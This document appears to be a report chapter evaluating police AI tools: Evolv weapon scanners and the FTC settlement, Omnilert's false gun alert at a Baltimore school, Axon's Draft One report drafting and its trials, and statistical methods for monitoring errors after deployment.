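The best protection for forecasts of place is a silent test like the one Mohler and colleagues ran in Kent, where the model made real forecasts that officers never saw. A police force could continue the test after launch by withholding a random sample of forecast boxes from its officers. A silent test keeps patrols from affecting the outcome, but the model has still learned from records that reflect where police patrolled in earlier years. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and places to the model, which would help if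 the patrol records were more reliable than those in Los Angeles.

Silent tests are harder to justify when the forecasts are about people, because police can't easily ignore a forecast that somebody is about to commit a stabbing. But without a silent test, a model can look less accurate because police used its forecasts to prevent crime. Suppose a model flags 100 people, 54 of whom would go on to be charged with a violent offence, and a mentoring scheme stops 20 of those 54 from offending. The model's precision falls from 54% to 34% because the scheme worked. If police had instead watched the 100 people more closely, they might have charged 60 of them, and the model would have looked more accurate. When a scheme has too few places for everyone flagged, police could offer the places by lottery and compare the two groups. The charge rate among those not offered a place would show how accurate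 the forecasts were, provided that police did not treat them differently because of their scores.

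## Weapon scanners and cameras that look for guns

An alarm from a weapon scanner is easier to check than a crime forecast, because a guard can open the bag. Misses are much harder to count, since nobody searches the people who walk through without an alarm. Schools, stadiums and hospitals buy most of this equipment, but New York's police have tried it too. Police also usually respond to its gun alerts. The two best-documented products are Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner, and Omnilert, software that looks for guns in security camera footage.

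### What Evolv claimed

An ordinary metal detector reacts to any metal, so people empty their pockets before they walk through. The Evolv Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, and its software is meant to tell a gun from a phone. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) quotes the company's promise of screening without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets". Ferguson was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which took Evolv to court in 2024.

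Evolv's chief executive said in 2021 that the company had tens of thousands of weapon signatures, covering "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The FTC alleged that the company also claimed to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

The complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, called the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal. I think that goes a little too far, since two devices that both detect metal can still differ in how often they flag keys as a gun. A buyer could measure this by sending the same people through both.

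### A test that found the problem and a report that left it out

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Its public report, released in March 2022, gave the scanner a score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised this as validation by a "fully independent third party".

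NCS4 had also written a longer report, which it did not publish. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, obtained it through a public records request. BBC News reported that the scanner missed large knives on 42% of 24 walks. IPVM gives a detection rate of 53% for all knives, and 0% for some types. The scanner detected micro-compact pistols 92% of the time and many other types of gun every time.

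These samples were small. NBC Chicago reported that the scanner missed micro-compact pistols on two walks, so a 92% detection rate implies about 24 walks. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate with these pistols is 1% to 27%. The evaluators noted that detection had been perfect until they made the test harder.

The public report averaged eight tests of metal detection to get a single score of 2.7. Knives had scored 1.3, so the other seven must have averaged about 2.9, and the knife failures lowered the published figure by only 0.2. Knife detection carried no more weight in the overall score than whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection. The testing also left out laptops and umbrellas, which commonly set off false alarms.

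IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents, including a draft agreement that names Evolv as the paying sponsor. Two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria, delivered their final version the day before the test, and then commented on at least 14 drafts of the report. In one draft, an Evolv employee deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". The public version also omitted the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers".

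NCS4 replied that Evolv had not edited the report directly, that the tracked changes were a way to collect feedback, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It also said that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which contradicts Evolv's advertising. NCS4's *Operational Exercise* web page now describes the tests as a service to vendors, who help define the criteria and review the draft report.

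Evolv said that it had never asked for changes to scores, but IPVM quotes an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept the score. Evolv also said that publishing the details would give attackers a blueprint. This argument is stronger, because a list of knives that get through would help an attacker, and Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* page offers the full report to qualified security staff who sign a non-disclosure agreement. But Evolv could have kept the details secret without advertising the favourable average as proof.

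The test itself predicted real-world performance reasonably well. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that the school's Evolv scanners had not detected. The evaluators had warned of this problem a year earlier, but schools could not have learned of it from the public report.

After the stabbing, the school raised the scanners' sensitivity, which works like a threshold in face recognition, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC doesn't explain whether this is a share of people scanned or of alarms. It is probably the share of people scanned, because it would be a very good result for such a scanner if half its alarms were correct. In a school of 1,000 students, that would mean about 500 needless bag checks every morning. In 2023, Evolv introduced another sensitive setting to catch more knives. The company said the setting would still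 miss some knives and might require extra staff, and it advised schools to add conveyor belts for harmless items. These additions remove much of the scanners' promised advantage over metal detectors.

Evolv also had to correct a claim about testing in Britain. It first suggested that a government security agency had tested the scanner, then said an independent company had "tested and validated" it. That company, Metrix NDT, said it had run tests but that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

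### A month in the New York subway

New York police tried Express at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect whether someone was carrying a gun, CBS News reported. Gizmodo reported that Evolv's chief executive at the time did not think the subway was a good place to use the product.

The police released the results about two months after the trial ended, following several requests from the news outlet City & State (2024). The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms, and officers recovered 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off an alarm, there were 130 alarms in all.

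| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per scan | 118 ÷ 2,749 | 4.3% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 118 ÷ 130 | 91% |
| Precision, counting any knife as a weapon | 12 ÷ 130 | 9% |
| Share of guns detected | guns found ÷ guns carried | unknown |

The police quoted the first figure, while critics such as a writer for Roosevelt House, a public policy institute in New York, used the second. Both are correct, and they differ for the same reason as the two error rates from London's early face recognition trials. The police did not say what kinds of knives they found. If some were ordinary pocketknives, fewer than 9% of alerts were for weapons the police were worried about.

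The trial could not measure how many guns the scanners would miss, because a gun carried through without an alarm would not have changed the police figures. Even a perfect scanner might have found nothing. If one rider in 5,000 carried a gun, there would be a 58% chance that none of the 2,749 riders did. Riders could also refuse the search, and those with guns had the most reason to. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* pointed out that the police statement did not give the number of refusals.

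Police could have measured the miss rate by sending plain-clothes officers through the scanner with unloaded guns, much as British forces can test facial recognition by placing people it should recognise in a crowd. If the scanner detected the gun on all of 60 walks, police could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one gun in 20. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 walks without a miss. The officers would have to vary the type of gun and where they carried it, because an average over guns that are easy to detect would hide the same kind of weakness that the stadium report did.

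### The Federal Trade Commission case

The FTC's complaint, filed in November 2024, alleged that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about detecting weapons and ignoring harmless items. According to Ferguson, a second count alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the stadium test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

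Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. On 5 December, a judge signed the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy, false alarms or test results without competent and reliable evidence, which qualified people must produce objectively, using methods their profession accepts. It does not require Evolv to publish unfavourable results or to test the scanner in real use.

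It also let some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them. Schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days could not cancel, presumably because they had seen the scanner working before they bought it. But pilots don't always tell buyers much, and New York learned little from its own.

Evolv said that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. Its interim chief executive said the inquiry was about "past marketing language", according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. The order doesn't require any change to the scanner, and the court made no finding about how well it works. But the complaint alleged that Express failed at its main purpose, detecting guns and knives reliably, when set to average sensitivity.

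Some customers remain satisfied. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that Granite School District in Utah called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and described a strong correlation between their arrival and a fall in weapons on campus. An imperfect scanner can deter students who don't know what it misses. However, a school mostly knows about the weapons it finds, so a fall in the number found is hard to interpret.

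### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland began using Omnilert in 2023 and now run it on thousands of existing cameras. The software flags objects that look like guns, and the company's staff review the images and forward the more convincing ones to the school system's safety office, which either cancels the alert or calls the police. Principals and other school staff also receive the alerts, but only for information.

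On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Safety staff and a police representative review it and cancel it |
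| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Police arrived about 17 minutes after the cancellation. According to the boys' lawsuit, eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys (described in Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The boys sued Omnilert, the school system and the police in November 2026.

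The software and the company's reviewer made the first mistake. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it (Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*). Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the alert mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand. According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%.

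That score was a poor guide to how often alerts need a police response. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts reaching the schools required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than four would require a call to the police. Some of the alerts that didn't require a call involved replica guns or objects that staff were right to check, so the lawsuit's claim, based on this finding, that more than 99% of alerts were false is an overstatement.

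The safety office cancelled the alert within two minutes, and a test of the detector would have recorded one more harmless false alert. The armed response happened because the principal did not see the cancellation. The principal had opened the alert on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The Banner reported that the inspector general found this could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department, yet nobody stopped the response. The school system said it had trained its administrators in person but had no attendance records to prove it.

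Omnilert says its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. A better detector would have prevented this incident, but any detector that sends thousands of alerts will produce false ones, so the school system needed a reliable way to cancel them. Random drills might not have exposed the weakness. If a cancelled alert reached the police once in a thousand times, 50 drills would have had only about a 5% chance of revealing it. In a simple, more targeted test, testers could have sent an alert to principals' phones, cancelled it while they were enlarging the picture, and seen whom they called.

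The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it looks at objects and does not consider race. This is weak evidence, since software can make more mistakes with some groups without using race as an input. Checking for bias would require comparing false alerts between groups of students. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white boys, which no test of the software could answer.

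### Missed guns and newer systems

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun its system allegedly missed. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and then himself. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit detection. These claims are unproven. Cameras of this kind can't detect a gun hidden in a pocket or a bag, however accurate the software is on clear pictures.

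Carder's article *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026), published in a security trade magazine, mentions a district whose detection system identified six real firearms. The system's detection rate cannot be calculated without the number of guns it missed.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania turned off Wi-AI, a newer detector that uses Wi-Fi signals, in November 2026 because it kept flagging everyday items as guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school was one of several that had agreed to help train the system. False alarms are to be expected while a company is still training its product, and a school can tolerate them if only the developers receive them until the error rate is known.

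## Generative AI in police reports and intelligence

Some police departments now use generative AI to write first drafts of their reports. Somebody can usually check a gun detector's alert within minutes, but a police report contains dozens of statements about who said and did what, and a prosecutor may rely on any of them months later. The best-known drafting product is Draft One, which Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched in April 2024. Researchers have since tested Axon's claim that Draft One saves time, but how often the finished reports are wrong is still largely unknown.

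### From a recording to a signed report

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. Most of its authors work for Axon. The officer uploads the body-camera video, and speech recognition software transcribes the audio. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, uses the transcript and Axon's instructions to write a narrative in the officer's voice. Where the transcript lacks something a report should contain, the model leaves a marked gap. Axon's sample report on a speeding driver has a gap for how the officer measured the speed. The officer must edit every gap before moving on, then sign the edited text with their full name.

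Draft One uses only audio, according to EFF. A knife on a table or a driver's shaking hands will be missing from the draft unless somebody mentions them. Some users told the US Justice Department's COPS Office that drafts also capture speech the officer does not remember hearing. That speech could be useful evidence, but an officer who signs a report containing it is vouching for something they don't recall.

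The speech software may mishear a word or attribute it to the wrong person, and the language model may then write a fluent sentence based on the error or add something nobody said. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) reports tests of another speech recogniser, Whisper, on body-camera footage. Whisper did well on routine traffic stops but was less accurate in chaotic scenes, where it repeated phrases or missed key details.

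### Axon's evidence

At the launch, Axon said that trials had saved officers about an hour of paperwork a day, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). It also advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that report-writing time had fallen by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that this number came from officers' estimates. Kulkarni and colleagues give a smaller saving, also reported by users, of 22 minutes per report, or 42%. In October 2026 Axon still claimed to halve report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026).

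Axon studied quality more carefully. In its *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, 24 outside experts in policing, law and equity scored each report from 1 to 5. Officers had written 59 of the reports alone and 59 with Draft One, and the experts did not know which were which.

| Quality | Officer alone | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
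| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Axon called the last two differences statistically significant, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.019. Neither would remain significant after the standard correction for five comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.01. The improvement in coherence is still plausible, since language models are good at producing tidy prose. Experts rated coherence as poor or very poor 19 times out of 118 when officers wrote alone, and 8 times out of 118 when they used Draft One.

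The five qualities did not include accuracy, and the experts received the reports without the footage, so a report with a false claim that a driver ran a red light could have scored full marks. Axon also did not randomly assign officers to use the tool, so the two sets of reports may have come from different kinds of officers. The study left out reports of more than 1,200 words, which may have made the task easier. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, cites customers who found that Draft One did worse on long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents.

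Axon also found that the Draft One reports used fewer highly active words, such as "run", to describe suspects' movements, and suggested that this might better support the presumption of innocence. But if a suspect did run, a milder word makes the report less accurate.

Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) reports that the company's racial bias studies "could not detect" a statistically significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. As in the face recognition tests, the samples may just have been too small to detect one. A buyer would also want to know the total number of mistakes, because drafts could be equally unreliable for all races.

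### Trials of the time savings

The best test of the time claim comes from Manchester, New Hampshire. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They registered their analysis plan in advance and used the department's records system to time 755 reports from opening to submission.

The table shows the results in minutes. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors.

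| Reports included | Average without Draft One | Difference with Draft One | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

The first row shows the planned analysis, which found no significant time saving but could not, on its own, rule out a very large one. A few reports seem to have stayed open for many hours, presumably because officers left to answer other calls, and these dominate the average. Excluding the long reports gives a much more precise estimate but could hide any effect on them.

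The researchers also compared proportional differences in time across all 755 reports, which reduces the influence of extreme values. By that measure, reports with Draft One took about 2% less time, with a plausible range from 20% less to 20% more. Savings of 42% or 82% of the total time per report are far outside that range.

However, the time recorded for each report included filling in separate entries for every witness and piece of property. If writing the narrative takes half of the total time, cutting that half by 42% would cut the total by 21%, which is close to the limit of what the trial could rule out. Draft One may therefore make writing the narrative a little faster without much effect on an officer's day.

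Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the officers afterwards for *Writing at the speed of hype*, and 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams says these officers were mistaken. The trial doesn't quite prove that, because the average would also be zero if half of the officers saved time and half lost it. But surveys can suggest a benefit that the department as a whole does not get, and Axon's figures come from surveys.

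Manchester decided not to buy the product. Adams says the quote for Draft One alone was about 11% of what the department had left after paying its staff. Few departments could run such a trial themselves. About three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

Adams warned KQED that the trial covered "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". Draft One ran on GPT-4 at the time, and language models have improved greatly since. A better model should leave officers fewer mistakes to fix, but they would still have to read the draft, add what they saw and fill in the forms. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because the time officers spent reviewing drafts offset the time they saved writing.

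Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, found that ADA, a tool for drafting witness statements, added an average of 18.5 minutes per incident. Hertfordshire Constabulary, a British police force, used it for video calls with victims of domestic abuse. In cases that led to an investigation, the call took six minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer. Most of the users interviewed nevertheless thought that ADA had made preparing statements faster. Officers were using the first version of the tool while helping to develop it, so a finished product might do better.

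### How accurate the reports are

In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers asked 92 police supervisors to assess the quality of 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, but the supervisors could not tell which. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly between the AI-assisted reports and the others, and they approved about 22% of each. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

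Like Axon's result, this one would not pass a correction for multiple comparisons, because its p-value was 0.038 and the supervisors rated several qualities. The supervisors also judged how accurate a report seemed rather than checking it against the video. The experiment randomly assigned the tool to officers, which is a clear advantage over Axon's study. It gives departments little reason to expect better reports, but it didn't measure how many facts were wrong.

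The Hertfordshire evaluation shows the mistakes in more detail, because users kept an error log. ADA described a woman's height and hair when nobody had mentioned them. It gave a man "a known history of violence" that had not come up in the interview, and added that the weather had been clear. These details are routine in witness statements, so to catch them an officer has to remember that the witness never said them. In another case, an officer wrote that a man had knocked the phone out of a victim's hand during an emergency call, while ADA wrote that he had taken it and disconnected the call. The developers reduced the number of invented details over time, but the researchers still found omissions were common.

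The best-known error in an AI-drafted report was harmless because it was too obvious to go uncorrected. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to a police sergeant quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). If the film had been a crime drama, the draft might have contained a threat that nobody in the room had made, and the officer could more easily have missed it.

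Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had trouble with Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in details such as names and addresses. After seven months of testing, officers complained in emails obtained by Forbes that it got names and number plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage. One said that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. That is a reasonable defence of the product, but it also shows that early praise, such as the Lafayette police chief's quote in Axon's marketing for Draft One (Axon, 2025), is weak evidence.

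Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any police reports written with the help of AI. In their memo, which EFF quotes, they cite "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" and leave open the possibility of accepting such reports later.

### A football match that never took place

Police can also make these mistakes with ordinary office software. In November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa hosted the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police had classed the match as high risk and sent an assessment to the city's safety advisory group, which supported a ban on visiting fans. The assessment referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham, a London club, on 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek team Olympiacos that day and had never played Maccabi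 (The Jewish Chronicle).

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. In January 2026 he admitted that the source was Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

Copilot was probably not the reason for the ban. The National (2026) reported that the police inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the force's report, including the invented match. The force had also overstated the number of Dutch officers at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam and claimed that fans had links to the Israeli army. A committee of MPs concluded that the force had been "overly reliant on inaccurate and unverified information" (McCaffrey (2026), in *West Midlands Police used AI to support Maccabi fan ban*).

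The claim about the match was easy to check because fixture lists are public, yet it reached the advisory group. As with face matches, no test of the software could have predicted whether anybody would check its answers. Guildford's first answer to MPs suggests that he did not know which documents contained AI-written text, and a force cannot count the errors in such text if its chief does not know where it has been used.

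### Why nobody can count the errors

EFF's 2025 investigation found that Draft One did not keep its drafts, so departments could not learn from comparing them with the reports officers signed. Axon promotes its audit logs as a safeguard, but EFF obtained examples and found that they showed little about how officers used the tool. Some of the editing also happens outside Draft One. Officers in Aurora, Colorado, typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise it there and then transfer it to the records system, a police spokesman told Westword.

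In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replies that Draft One mirrors how police have always worked, by saving only the final, approved report, and that officers remain fully responsible for the report's content. Departments did not normally keep officers' rough drafts, but an officer who wrote the rough draft can explain where a statement came from. When a report written with Draft One contains a false statement, the draft is the best evidence of whether the software or the officer put it there.

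Police can keep drafts, but doing so creates work. If a Hertfordshire case goes to court, police have to disclose the first version of the transcript and any amended version. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected this to add at least three documents per case.

Saved drafts would show only the mistakes that officers corrected. To estimate how many they missed, a department could use another Draft One feature, which plants errors in drafts to check that officers are reading them. Suppose officers correct 180 real errors in 1,000 drafts and catch 90% of the planted ones. If they are equally good at spotting both kinds, the drafts contained about 200 real errors, and 20 remain in the signed reports. But planted errors are probably easier to notice. If officers catch only 60% of the real ones, there were 300, and 120 remain. Checking a random sample of signed reports against the footage would take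 longer, but would avoid assuming that officers spot both kinds equally well. Some departments have instead switched safeguards off, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025).

California has passed a law on AI-written police reports, S.B. 524. Briefly's *California Lawmakers*, written before the bill passed, describes it as requiring police to label reports written wholly or partly by AI and keep the first draft. Officers would also have to sign to confirm that they had read the report and that its facts were correct. Adams objects that the law does not cover the instructions that vendors give the model, which also shape the report. If police keep the first drafts, researchers could for the first time compare large numbers of them with the signed versions.

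Those comparisons would still miss officers who use a chatbot on their own. Adams found police discussing this on an online forum within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023, none of the police executives in his classes at the FBI National Academy came from an agency with a policy on language models. By 2026 about half did.

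## How errors are monitored after deployment

Post-deployment monitoring is the continued measurement of a system's errors and outcomes after it enters use. Police can count an AI system's errors only if records show them, so monitoring consists largely of creating those records. For example, a department that does not keep the drafts of its AI-written reports cannot count the mistakes its officers corrected.

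### What a published record can show

The simplest method is to publish every alert and its outcome. The Metropolitan Police publishes a line for each deployment, listing the number of faces, the alerts, how officers classified them and what they did next. This lets outsiders find mistakes that an annual total would hide. The line for Bromley on 29 September 2026 lists seven alerts and four arrests, but has a zero in every column for true and false alerts. The line for Uxbridge two days later gives a false alert rate of 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, a hundred times as much.

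Evaluators can use a record of alerts to estimate precision and the false positive identification rate (FPIR), but a run without errors doesn't mean the true error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*.

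Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its cameras "100 percent" accurate after scanning 180,000 faces and getting 61 alerts, all correct. These are good results, but by the 3/*n* rule the FPIR could still be as high as 1 in 60,000, and up to about 5% of alerts could be wrong in the long run. For the 353,000 faces that Essex scanned without a recorded false alert, the same rule gives the upper limit of 1 in 118,000 mentioned earlier.

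The sample size needed depends on the claim. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes an immigration enforcement trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead, which had no false alerts in about 7,500 faces. That puts the true rate below about 1 in 2,500, enough to meet the trial's target of 1 in 1,000. The sample was too small to show that the system was doing as well as London's, which had about one false alert per 270,000 faces in 2026.

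If there is one error, the upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, and with two errors it is about 6.3/*n*. These limits are somewhat too low for a street camera, because the trials are not fully independent. Somebody who resembles a person on the watchlist and walks past every morning can set off the same false alert many times.

### Comparing groups when errors are rare

Checking whether false alerts fall equally on different groups takes far more data. The comparison depends on the number of errors, so it takes longer when the system makes fewer of them. The table gives the rough sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, using London's 2026 false alert rate.

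| Difference in false alert rates | Groups compared | False alerts needed | Faces scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as high | Two of equal size | 17 | 4.6 million |
| Twice as high | Two of equal size | 70 | 19 million |
| Twice as high | One is a tenth of the crowd | 130 | 35 million |

After eight of ten false alerts in a year involved Black people, the Metropolitan Police said the imbalance would "remain under careful review", the BBC reported. At the 2026 rate of scanning, the force would need more than three years of data to have a good chance of detecting that one group's false alert rate was twice another's, if the two groups were the same size. By comparison, scanning 3,000 faces without a false alert is enough to show that the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000.

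London recorded 17 false alerts up to mid-October 2026. That would be just enough to detect a fivefold difference in false alert rates between ethnic groups, but the published record does not include ethnicity. Comparing the rates also requires the ethnic make-up of the crowd, which observers could estimate by counting a sample of passers-by at each deployment, without storing images of their faces.

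A force that wants an answer sooner can test recordings of volunteers walking against a much longer watchlist, as the National Physical Laboratory did. This produces more errors to compare, but the pattern of errors may be different with the shorter watchlists police use on the street.

### Looking for misses

These records do not include misses, but misses are common enough for a small test to measure. A force can run such a test by sending known volunteers past the cameras, as the College of Policing recommends. The same test can measure how long the system takes to raise an alert, which matters if a wanted person is walking away.

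If the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 85% for one group and 75% for another, about 250 independent walks by each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The force should recruit as many different volunteers as it can. If it doesn't tell its operators when the volunteers are coming, it can also measure how often a correct alert leads officers to the right person.

Another method is to check a random sample of cases in which the system raised no alert. This works badly for live facial recognition. If London's cameras missed about 750 people in 4.65 million faces, as the laboratory's TPIR implies, that is one miss in about 6,200, and a random sample of 1,000 faces would probably contain none. Police could not draw such a sample anyway, because the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match, according to the government guide *Police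 use of facial recognition*.

Random checks are more useful where recordings exist and misses are less rare. Suppose a gunshot detection company dismisses 10,000 sounds in a month. Independent listeners check a random 500 and judge five to be gunfire. That suggests about 100 missed shots, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 230. The listeners could narrow the range by including a larger share of sounds that were nearly classified as gunfire, as long as they corrected for the uneven sampling.

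### Checking the reviewers and keeping the evidence

In British police forces, an operator and then an investigator check a match from a database search, but the second check is not blind. The investigator sees only matches that the operator has confirmed, so agreement between them reveals little about how often the operator is wrong. A blind reviewer would not know what the operator had decided or how highly the software had scored the match.

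Two reviewers working blind can both wrongly accept a close lookalike, so a force should add to their work some pairs of pictures for which it knows the answer, including wrong candidates from solved cases. The share of wrong pairs that reviewers accept gives an error rate for the human check. The police have so far asked the public to trust this check without such evidence.

Monitoring errors requires records of the software version, the threshold, the pictures compared, each person's decision and the eventual outcome. For generated text, the records must include the first draft. The Information Commissioner's Office's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) found a good example. The two Welsh forces assess every retrospective face search afterwards and report the statistics at oversight meetings.

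British forces destroy the watchlist after each live deployment. This protects the people on it but prevents auditors from rerunning the comparison later. Keeping the watchlist photo and camera image behind each alert for a limited time would be enough to investigate false alerts.

### Testing again after an update

A test result describes one version of the software, so the National Physical Laboratory's (2026) results for Corsight's Apollo 4 may not hold for a later version. The College of Policing notes that each algorithm uses its own kind of template, so police have to convert their pictures into templates again when they change algorithms. They may also need to change the threshold, because a score of 55 in one version may not mean the same in the next.

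A force can test an update to its gait recognition system fairly cheaply by keeping a set of recorded walks by volunteers and running both versions on it. Suppose the old version recognises 820 of 1,000 walks. The new one misses 30 of those but recognises 10 that the old one missed, so the total falls to 800. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in 100 times. If each version were instead tested on a different set of 1,000 walks, a difference of two percentage points could easily occur by chance.

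The recordings should stay secret from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its product to them. Replaying them can't reveal a problem with new cameras or poorer watchlist pictures, so a force that changes either needs to send volunteers past the live system again.

### What British law and guidance require

In the most important British judgment on testing, the Court of Appeal found in August 2020 that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its system for racial or gender bias. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought the case after the force scanned him twice, once at a protest. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their policies could affect different groups. The Law Gazette reported that the force had breached this duty before and during both deployments and was still in breach.

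According to the judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, a witness for the supplier, NEC, said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. But balanced training data doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and Bridges's expert witness acknowledged that he could not say whether the system was biased. In her slides *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, notes that there had been no access to the manufacturer's information and no proper testing. She concludes that a public body cannot rely on a lack of evidence to meet its duty.

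Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present the case as a question of whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. It is sensible to give this work to the police force, which has or can get the watchlist, the software and the records of alerts, while a passer-by has none of these.

However, Goudie (2020) explains in *PSED* that the duty concerns how a public body makes decisions, not what results it achieves. The court thought good processes led to better decisions and made authorities accountable. But a force could follow a careful process and still commission a test too small to find a real difference.

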